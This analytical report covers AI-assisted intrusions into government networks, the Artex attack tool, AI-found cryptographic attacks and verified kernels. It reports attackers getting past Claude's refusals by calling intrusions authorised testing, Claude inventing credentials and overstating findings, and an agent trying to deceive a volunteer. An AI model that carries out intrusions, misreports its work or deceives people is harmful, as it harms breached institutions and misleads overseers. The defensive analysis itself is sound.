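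The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. A person had to approve the step from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords on especially sensitive systems, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

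Two examples in the same account show how little attention the operators needed to give. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Taking the longer times, a person needs 30 minutes for both jobs, so one operator could supervise 16 such pairs in an eight-hour day:

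480 / 30 = 16

The real number would be lower, because people also had to build the system and check its results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and "critical" discoveries that were public information. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Experts told Breaking Defense (2025) that the AI contributed to the time-consuming routine work, from looking for weak points to writing up the results.

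Some independent researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would have let other defenders look for the group or check it. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was a few per second.

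The complaint about evidence is still valid. Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on what counts as tactical work, and it didn't publish its reasons for blaming China. But the doubt about what models can do is harder to defend now, because ten months after Anthropic noticed the campaign, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a human operator directing them.

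### Nine Mexican government bodies

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI models to break into nine Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the campaign and reconstructed it partly from the attacker's conversations with Claude. The reported victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments. These bodies hold a lot of personal data, but the breached systems were ordinary administrative ones.

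Gambit credited Claude with about three-quarters of the commands that the attacker ran remotely on the victims' systems. The attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt, which suggests that a person was guiding the work fairly closely. Claude objected at first, but the attacker got around this by describing the work as an authorised search for flaws. The attacker also used an OpenAI model to analyse the collected data.

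Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's account of how the attacker used AI. The size of the theft is less certain. Gambit put it at about 150 gigabytes, including data on 195 million taxpayer records. That number exceeds Mexico's population but is possible, because a tax register can contain companies, dead people and duplicates. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems.

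Gambit didn't link the attacker to any known group and thought that one person had run the campaign. If so, the case is in one respect more worrying than the one Anthropic disclosed, because one person got into nine government bodies in about seven weeks, which would previously have required a team. A state already has teams of hackers and gains mainly speed from AI. A lone attacker would also mean that any defender who assumed only states would attempt this was wrong.

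### The Artex intrusions

In August 2026 a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released Artex, a free tool for testing a network's defences. It relies on an outside AI model to direct agents that carry out the steps of an intrusion. The user states the objective in ordinary language and needs to do little else.

Hackers soon adapted Artex. Li denied responsibility for their crimes and took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals and states have used Artex against government agencies and dozens of important industries. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and others are probably hidden behind firewalls.

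The FBI warned in its 13 November alert that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. The attackers mostly used inexpensive Chinese models. Amazon found that one operation didn't pay for its AI. It stole other people's credentials for AI services and used them to fund its search for more credentials, according to Greig. Defenders therefore can't assume that an attacker's own budget limits the number of attempts.

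Within a few weeks, reports linked Artex to three American government systems. The first was a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyze open-source intelligence, which comes from news, commercial satellite images and other material that isn't secret. Officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into it, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a New York Times report. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, another secondary account, adds that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was reportedly affected at the same time. Nobody has said publicly what the hackers took, if anything.

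The second was the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database of warrants, fugitives, missing persons and criminal histories. Officials and outside experts thought hackers linked to China had likely used Artex here too, but they were less certain than they were about the CIA system. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed an investigation but did not name a culprit or describe any losses (Starks 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). A foreign intelligence service might use the database to find out whether police are looking for one of its people.

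The third victim was the Agriculture Department, where the attack caused outages in the online systems that pay farmers. It isn't clear what a foreign intelligence service would want from those systems. Spies normally try to avoid outages, which bring in technicians who may find the intrusion. The hackers may have made a mistake, or the AI agents may have attacked whatever they could reach.

The New York Times reported on 4 December that officials had become more confident of a Chinese link since the first signs in November. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, notes that the newspaper was still unsure how significant the breaches were. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and China has historically denied such accusations.

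The use of Artex in all three attacks is by itself weak evidence of Chinese involvement, because anyone could download the tool and criminals use it widely, though the New York Post treated it as a major sign. Stronger evidence comes from Microsoft, which has said that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use Artex, and from the Texas security firm SpyCloud, which gave the Times research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Records from an attacker's server can reveal targets and working habits, which are harder to share than software. But the officials spoke anonymously, and the government hasn't published a formal attribution.

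### Were the American systems classified?

Some headlines reported that the hackers had reached classified systems. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* had a headline about "classified CIA, FBI systems", but the Reuters story below called the systems only "sensitive". AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) ran the same story without "classified" in its headline.

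A person who knew about the CIA and ODNI breach said it "did not involve our classified networks or classified information" (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Another said the disruption was over and hadn't affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Both were anonymous and had some interest in reassuring people, but their account fits the system's purpose, since analysts need an internet connection to follow public sources.

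The FBI database is almost certainly in the unclassified tier too. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) describes it as available to local, state and federal law enforcement agencies, and a local police officer checking a stolen car doesn't have a Secret clearance. There is no reason to think the Agriculture Department's payment systems were classified either.

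The CIA and ODNI breach could still do harm. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary would gain most from seeing what analysts search for, which reveals American priorities and blind spots. As with metadata, records of what analysts read can be sensitive even when the material is public. If 40 CIA analysts opened the same newspaper article about a shipyard in one week, for example, that fact might be secret.

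### Canada and the Greek foreign ministry

On 30 November 2026 the Canadian government announced that it had detected several weeks of unauthorised activity on its networks, apparently involving AI-enabled tools. While investigating, the foreign ministry discovered a breach of the website where companies apply for export permits. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) dates the discovery to 25 November. Technicians took the site offline and restored it on 28 November.

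Companies use Canada's export permit site to apply for permits to export military and strategic goods, and they filed 5,724 applications in 2025, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada's Military Export Permit System* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could use these applications to learn who is buying which military components, and perhaps which small manufacturer would be a good target for a supply-chain compromise. The government hasn't disclosed whether the intruders took any of this information. The site was a web service for outside companies, so this was also a breach of an unclassified system.

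The claim that attackers used AI comes from Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, which makes it more authoritative than an anonymous briefing. But she said only that the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, and ThreatRoundup points out that neither official statement gives the evidence. Investigators might have recognised a tool such as Artex, or they might have inferred automation from the speed of the attack. Speed would be much weaker evidence, because hackers have used automatic scanners for decades. Canada also hasn't named a culprit or described what the human operators did. Its cyber security centre had said in October that people still chose the targets in attacks of this type.

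Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026) reports that the chief information officer's office warned that some public websites might go offline as a precaution while staff installed security patches. An attacker can therefore interrupt public services without damaging them, if the government takes them offline to protect them.

Public accounts also link AI to an intrusion into the Greek foreign ministry, but who carried it out is still disputed, so the case is little evidence of which states are using AI in this way. A breach of a foreign ministry also doesn't establish which tier the intruders reached, because diplomats use ordinary email and public websites as well as classified telegrams.

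### AI after the theft

David Lin, a former official commenting on the 2025 campaign, told Breaking Defense that assessing networks and sifting stolen files for intelligence value are two of the most time-consuming parts of a cyber operation. In that campaign, Claude sorted one technology company's data by intelligence value, and a person reviewed the results only before the final decision on what to take.

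Leaked files from a Chinese company called ZRON describe AI models that turn stolen diplomatic mail into intelligence reports. If the description is accurate, the models do work that intelligence services have traditionally given to translators and analysts, which would matter even if the mail was stolen without AI.

An illustration with the 60,000 emails that Storm-0558 took from the State Department shows the possible gain. Assume that 60 of them are important, and that a model finds 90% of the important ones but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would select:

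0.9 × 60 + 0.01 × 59,940 ≈ 653 emails

At a minute each, an analyst could read these emails in about 11 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the full set. The analyst would miss six important emails, but an understaffed agency would probably have missed many more. The analyst would save even more time on a collection in several languages.

The model's mistakes do little harm here because a person reads every selected email. Mistakes are harder to catch in a finished intelligence report, where an invented sentence about a minister's negotiating position may look reasonable, than in a stolen password list, where an invented password fails as soon as somebody tries it. The analyst would have to check the sentence against the original email, which uses up some of the time saved.

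The ZRON files don't prove that such a system works well, since a company's documents may describe a plan or exaggerate a product for customers. The files describe how a model processes diplomatic mail, but they don't prove that AI stole the mail, that any particular government's mail went through the system, or that an intelligence service acted on the reports. They also don't show that anyone broke a high-assurance cipher, since a thief can get readable mail from an ordinary email server.

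Even so, the files are a reason to doubt the common assumption that an adversary with too much material will leave most of it unread. The Soviets reportedly had too few staff to decipher all of the traffic John Walker helped them read. Automation would loosen that limit. It would also make old recordings of encrypted traffic more valuable, because an agency that obtained a key years later could search the whole archive at once.

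### Speed, known flaws and stealth

Officials thought that AI had most likely let the hackers in the Artex cases carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, similarly describes widely available tools that breach corporate networks within hours and overwhelm their defenders. The attacks were often unoriginal. Constantin reports that Artex typically bombards a target with attacks on known, unpatched flaws. Canada's cyber security centre also said that many of the techniques and flaws were well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster.

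Defenders can stop attacks on known flaws by installing patches, but governments have trouble patching everything, and AI agents are good at finding what they missed. An attacker who used to check an agency's ten most obvious systems can now check all of them. The FBI warned that Artex is adept at exploiting supplier portals, old services and other systems that get less attention.

The same search can also find a way in through suppliers. Greig reports that Artex agents have mapped which organisations trust each other and then broken into weakly protected vendors. Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed users of Artex to a supply-chain attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The SolarWinds intruders pursued only a few of the customers they reached, but automation gives supply-chain attackers less reason to be selective.

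"You can move very, very fast, but you're trading off on stealth," said Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, as quoted by Constantin. Lin added that attackers also lose depth, by which he presumably meant that they get less far into a network and establish themselves less securely there. According to the FBI's alert, Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off defenders' sensors, which supports Lin's point about stealth.

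Intruders can also gain by working slowly and quietly. In August, the US government blamed a Chinese company for hacking NASA and the Senate. The company's hacking ran from 2018 to 2026, according to an FBI affidavit described in CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) describes another group, which hid its programs deep inside victims' operating systems. Pete Renals of Palo Alto Networks, which tracked the group, said the hackers collected what they wanted while staying just below the level that would draw too much attention.

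Which method is better depends on what the attacker wants. Imagine that a team has time for either five patient intrusions or 100 automated ones. The patient method gets into 60% of its targets and stays unnoticed in 90% of those. The automated method gets into only 20% and stays unnoticed in a quarter of those. The expected numbers of undetected intrusions are:

5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the patient method

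100 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 for the automated method

An intelligence service that wants information from any of 100 government offices does better with fast, automated attacks. But if it wants one particular embassy's traffic, its chance of success is 54% with a slow, patient intrusion and 5% with automation. High-assurance channels are usually specific targets like that embassy. A state can also use both methods at once, and the alarms from the fast attacks may distract the people who would otherwise notice the slow one.

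A noisy attack fails only if somebody responds in time. If a security team reviews its alerts every eight hours, an alert goes unread for four hours on average. Some Artex intrusions gain privileged access in under three hours.

AI-assisted attacks may not have to be noisy. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Amazon executives as saying that attackers using these tools can blend in, even though the tools leave recognisable traces. This may not contradict Lin. An agent that tries hundreds of known flaws is easy to notice, but once it has an employee's password, its activity can look like that employee's work.

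The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. The nearly unchanged evasion scores in Irregular's tests give this view some support. But the agent that tried to trick an open-source volunteer during AISI's tests, three months after Maschmeyer wrote, makes it harder to assume that AI will stay weak at deception.

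The public cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the hackers sent their requests to its servers, and Artex is easy to recognise because many people have a copy. A careful state could run an open-weight model on its own machines, use private tools and work more slowly. Investigators who found such an intrusion might never learn that the attackers had used AI. The known cases therefore show that AI-assisted attacks can be fast and careless, but they don't show how common slower, more careful ones are.

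### Classified networks

No public evidence establishes that an AI-assisted intrusion reached an accredited classified network. Nobody has shown that any of the American, Canadian or Mexican systems was classified, and Anthropic did not say what kind of government networks the 2025 group entered. The only public claims that AI has broken into classified systems concern the authorised Mythos test.

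Real protection probably explains part of this. Most of the known attacks began with systems reachable from the internet, and a properly isolated network has none. Artex's agents, at least as press accounts describe them, are also directed by an outside model, which they could not reach from an air-gapped network. Speed is also of little use to an AI attacker that has to wait for a person to carry a disk across the gap.

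The protection would be weaker against an attacker who had already gotten into a classified network. Classified networks such as NSANet share some software with public websites, so attacks on known flaws in that software could work there too until administrators installed the fixes.

It's also too early for official silence to be very reassuring. The Pentagon took nearly two years to confirm publicly that the 2008 worm had reached its classified networks, and the Artex and Canadian intrusions came to light only in November 2026. Investigators may still find that the hackers went further than officials first believed, as Microsoft's customers learned after Storm-0558. If a classified network was breached, the government would have strong reasons not to announce it.

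## Mathematical evidence on encryption and verified software

An adversary that can't get into a classified network can still record its encrypted traffic wherever that traffic crosses commercial lines. Whether the adversary can ever read the recordings depends partly on mathematics, a field in which AI systems produced several surprising results in the second half of 2026.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

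A mathematical guarantee about a cipher is usually weaker than it sounds. The one-time pad is provably secure against any amount of computing, as long as nobody reuses a page. The Venona project could decrypt some Soviet messages because pages had been reused. Almost no other cipher has a proof like that. For public-key encryption, in which a published key locks a message and a different, private key opens it, cryptographers usually prove that anyone who can break the method can also solve a certain mathematical problem. They believe the problem is hard because capable people have worked on it for decades without finding a fast solution, but they haven't proved it, and a better algorithm could suddenly end that confidence.

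Symmetric encryption lacks even a conditional proof of this kind. The standard US cipher, AES, mixes the message with the key in repeated rounds, and cryptographers trust it because 25 years of attacks have barely improved on guessing the key. The best published attack on its 128-bit version is about four times faster than trying every key. A large quantum computer would help more, since it could search 2^256 keys in roughly 2^128 steps, but that many steps is still far out of reach. The drawback of symmetric encryption is that someone must first get the same key to both ends.

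RSA, the oldest public-key method still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, and recovering the two primes from 3,233 takes a little longer. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem and need much shorter keys. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both, because in 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that solves both problems quickly on such a machine.

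Post-quantum cryptography replaces these problems with others that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. The leading candidates use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given point, which is easy in two dimensions but apparently very hard in a thousand.

The same problem can also appear as a set of equations with small errors added. As a toy example, take the secret numbers 3 and 5 and do all arithmetic as on a clock with 17 hours:

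4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which is 13 on the clock. Publish 14.

2 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 51, which is 0 on the clock. Publish 16.

An attacker who treats the published equations as exact gets 13 and 14, which are far from the secret. With only two unknowns, the attacker can still find the secret by trying every possibility, but ML-KEM-1024, the version of the US key-exchange standard that the NSA requires for national security systems, has 1,024 unknowns.

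A large table of random coefficients would make the keys inconveniently big, so the US standards use "structured" lattices, in which the table follows a repeating pattern. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine a block that would otherwise need 65,536. However, an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

### The RSA factoring records

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and the computation used idle machines.

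So these records came from better engineering, and the underlying method was already public. That method is the number field sieve, and for a number N its cost grows roughly as:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. This supports Weis's view that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break a 1,024-bit key. A 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one.

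Factoring records still matter for old traffic, because US civilian standards allowed 1,024-bit keys until the end of 2013 and messages from that period may still be sensitive. The 829-bit record had stood for six years, probably in part because few people had both the skill and the inclination to do the tedious work of improving on it. Coding agents have made that kind of work much easier.

### Anthropic's lattice result

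Anthropic shared a set of lattice results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published them on 30 November. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that unreleased Claude models found the main result, a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and its digital-signature companion, ML-DSA.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time. Cryptographers had assumed that an attacker's work would grow exponentially with the size of the lattice, and quasi-polynomial growth is far slower. Two simplified formulas show the difference:

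| Size n | Exponential: 2^n | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |

The simplified formula leaves out enormous factors, so the real algorithm needs far more operations than the last column shows. If that column were accurate, ML-KEM would be in serious trouble. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the outside cryptographers' Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack needs far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

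The standards also increase security in a way that helps the new attack less. The attack's advantage appears as each structured block gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep every block at 256 and add more blocks instead. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) advised organisations already using these standards to do nothing for now, since a hurried change of keys or algorithms would be riskier than the attack.

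Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which seems about right. *Short Stickelberger Class Relations and Application to Ideal-SVP* (Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski, 2017) had already described a quantum attack that exploited this kind of repeating pattern in simpler lattices. Anthropic's attack goes further because it applies to some versions of the problem on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will ever reach practical sizes. The group also mentions separate recent attacks that use ordinary computers against structured lattices. These build on another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and they run only slightly faster than exponential time.

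Some of Anthropic's results were good for defenders. It reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Other parts of its work strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. A strong model's failure to find an attack is useful evidence of security, but its weight depends on how much effort went into the search. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each.

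### The discoveries nobody has described

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office stated that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". These discoveries are potentially more serious than what Anthropic published, but the agencies judged that they did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release the same day, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

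The agencies named no algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice within hours. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

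Anthropic's lattice paper is probably not what worried the NSA. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency referred to companies in the plural and left the lattice standards in place. The NSA is also urging everyone to adopt those standards quickly, which it would be unlikely to do if it feared an attack on lattices.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, thinks the discovery concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He gives three main reasons. First, the agencies mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, so the new attack probably runs on ordinary ones. Second, the NSA listed the common 256-bit curves among the unapproved methods operators should look for, but accepted RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. Third, it accepted "hybrid" key exchange, which combines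 ML-KEM with an older method, after years of advising against it.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so it can leave out a sound one. Matishak and Martin add that none of the listed methods were approved for national security systems anyway. The change on hybrids is harder to dismiss as routine.

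People who may know more have given somewhat conflicting hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the migration as a strategic priority, not an emergency. Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

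The disagreement may partly be about the word "broken". Cryptographers use it for any attack clearly faster than the designers intended. A 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps to break. If a new attack needed only 2^100, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years to finish the attack. If the attack needed 2^80 steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Nobody outside the briefings can tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

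Some widely used public-key method is probably weaker than people thought, since three US agencies, British officials and a briefed company all indicated this. The method could plausibly be P-256, but that has not been established. In October, Anthropic researchers had published a result about NIST's curves. According to *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026), the result cleared the curves of the suspicion that the NSA had hidden a back door in them, as it had in Dual EC. However, the curves could still be weak even if nobody sabotaged them.

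The phrase "immediate and widespread" is less reassuring for an embassy than for a bank customer. If breaking one key costs ten million dollars, criminals will leave ordinary web traffic alone, but an intelligence service might pay that much for a key protecting a foreign minister's instructions to negotiators.

If Valsorda is right about the curves, accredited systems may have some protection from the rumoured weakness, because networks that followed the NSA's rules should be using P-384 or larger. Commercial apps are more exposed, though Ryan notes that Signal and iMessage already include ML-KEM in their designs. Every method on the NSA's list is a public-key method, so the symmetric keys that an NSA-led system issues to cipher machines should also be unaffected, unless the system that delivers them depends on a weak public-key method, which the public can't check.

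Soghoian raises another possibility, that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses and kept quiet to use them. There is no public evidence for this. But if any agency found the attack years ago, it might already have read some of the traffic it had recorded, and a foreign agency would have had the same reasons to keep quiet.

### Moving from one doubtful problem to another

The NSA's current rules for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, allow only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. Both rest on structured lattices, in which Anthropic had just lowered its long-term confidence. Governments are therefore moving quickly from one family of mathematical problems to another that has been under attack for much less time.

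For most systems this is still the better choice. The older methods will fail against a large quantum computer that needs far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack, and at least one of them may already be weaker on ordinary machines. NIST (2026) assessed the research Anthropic had reported and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Valsorda finds the lattice result reassuring because it shows that AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found nothing better. That is partly fair, but the companies haven't published all their findings.

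The larger concern is that key exchange and general-purpose signatures would both depend on the mathematics of structured lattices, so a practical attack on these lattices in 2033, for example, would defeat both at once. CIRG recommends using the largest version of each standard, which the NSA already requires, and combining methods with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker would have to solve two unrelated problems. Such a hybrid provides less protection than it seems to if AI has just weakened the older method, because security then depends entirely on the lattice method.

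A government could also use more conservative mathematics. FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method based on unstructured lattices, has a public key of 21,520 bytes at its highest security level, compared with 1,568 bytes for ML-KEM-1024. The larger key would make little difference to an embassy on an ordinary internet line, but it would take about 72 seconds to send over a military radio link carrying 2,400 bits a second, compared with about five for ML-KEM. A single standard for every system therefore forces diplomats to accept a compromise that mainly benefits users of small devices and slow links. Their governments could give them a second layer based on FrodoKEM or on error-correcting codes, but would then have more software to examine and maintain.

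The NSA has been more conservative about firmware, the software built into a device. CNSA 2.0 also permits signing it with methods that rely only on hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. These methods don't depend on lattices, and cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades. The caution makes sense because the NSA warns that the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware may be impossible to change after purchase. For everything else, the agency wants buyers to demand enough spare memory and processing power to switch algorithms again.

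### Two sets of deadlines

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which sets dates for civilian agencies. National security systems follow the NSA's separate schedule, and news reports sometimes confuse the two schedules.

| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | New purchases must support CNSA 2.0 | 1 January 2027 |
| National security systems | Phase out equipment that cannot support it | End of 2030 |
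| National security systems | Use CNSA 2.0 algorithms | End of 2031 |
| Civilian agencies | Post-quantum key exchange on the most important systems | 2030 |
| Civilian agencies | Post-quantum signatures on the most important systems | 2031 |
| Civilian agencies | Finish the whole migration | 2035 |

The civilian dates come from Matishak and Martin, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. He may mean the earlier date for the most important systems. The NSA's 2030 and 2031 dates come from its 2024 guidance, which allows exceptions. The agency had long expected the full transition of national security systems to take until 2035.

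The Pentagon set its own deadlines in a quantum strategy it released alongside the order, according to *Pentagon's quantum strategy ‘a first step’ in preparing for the future* (Graham, 2026). All these dates could change. After the December announcement, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older civilian standards.

Meeting them will be difficult. Officials have to find every use of a public-key method, including in equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists, and then test and approve each replacement. NSANet's failure in November showed that hurried changes can disrupt a classified network. Soghoian worries that the upgrade will be as large as the year-2000 repairs but without the years of planning.

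### A cable that must stay secret for 25 years

The end date of a migration matters less for confidentiality than it appears to, because an adversary can store traffic now and decrypt it later. NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

Suppose a foreign ministry sends a cable in 2026 that would endanger a source if anyone read it before 2051. The ministry still uses a vulnerable public-key method to agree on the encryption key, and it finishes replacing that method at the end of 2035. An adversary records all the ministry's cables. The table shows how many years too early the adversary can read two of them, depending on when it learns to break the method.

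| Year of the break | Cable sent in 2026 (secret until 2051) | Cable sent in 2035 (secret until 2060) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 21 years too early | 25 years too early, as soon as the ministry sends it |
| 2040 | 11 years too early | 20 years too early |
| 2050 | 1 year too early | 10 years too early |
| 2060 | Safe | Safe |

If the old method is broken in 2040, the ministry will have met its deadline five years earlier, but every cable it sent by that method between 2016 and 2035 will no longer be secret. To protect them all, the old method must remain unbroken until 2060. If the ministry finished in 2030 instead, the method would have to last only until 2055, and the cables from the five years in between would be safe from this attack. The ministry cannot protect the 2026 cable once the adversary has a copy.

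Migration plans usually schedule key exchange before signatures because a recorded key exchange stays vulnerable for as long as the recording exists. An adversary who learns to forge signatures in 2040 can't use them to impersonate an ambassador in 2026.

The example assumes that the adversary captured the right traffic and has the resources to break each key. A good key exchange creates a new key for every session, so reading a decade of cables might mean breaking thousands of keys. If each key took a lot of resources to break, the adversary would use metadata to choose which to break, perhaps starting with the embassy in a capital where negotiations were under way. Breaking the key exchange wouldn't expose symmetric keys that a courier delivered by hand, though a clerk like John Walker might have copied them.

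An AI system could also break encryption without a quantum computer by finding a better algorithm. It could do so in a week, and its owner could keep the discovery secret. Many migration plans started from an estimate of when engineers would build a quantum computer, which requires solving physical problems that outsiders can partly observe. Planners can't sensibly predict when an AI system will find a better algorithm, which is a good reason to migrate the longest-lived secrets first.

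### A kernel with a proof

Sound encryption doesn't help if an intruder controls the computer that does the encrypting. Mathematicians can help protect that computer by proving that a program on it does exactly what its designers specified. Such a proof doesn't depend on an unsolved problem being hard. If it is correct, no future algorithm can overturn it, so an attacker has to look for something the proof doesn't cover.

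The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel developed in Australia. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A flaw in it could let a program that handles unclassified data read secrets belonging to another program on the same machine.

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) proved that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves as a precise specification requires. A computer program checked every step of the proof. The result rules out classes of common errors, such as writing outside the intended area of memory, which attackers have exploited for decades. The researchers found more than 140 bugs in the C code while working on the proof. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on one type of processor, and showed that a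 properly configured kernel stops one program from reading or altering another's data without permission.

The cost was extraordinary. The original proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. For each line of code, that comes to:

200,000 / 8,700 ≈ 23 lines of proof

(20 × 220 working days) / 8,700 ≈ half a day of work

Linux, the operating system that runs many government servers, has about 40 million lines of code. At half a day per line, proving it correct would take roughly 90,000 person-years, and that is optimistic because nobody designed Linux to be easy to verify. Developers who want the benefit of seL4 therefore usually run ordinary software on top of a small verified kernel to contain the damage when that software fails.

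### The helicopter that testers could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer so that seL4 separated the flight-critical software from less trusted programs, such as the camera software.

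*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) describes a red team's attack on the helicopter in 2015. The team had six weeks, control of the camera's partition from the start, and more access to the computer network than a real attacker could expect. It could not break out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

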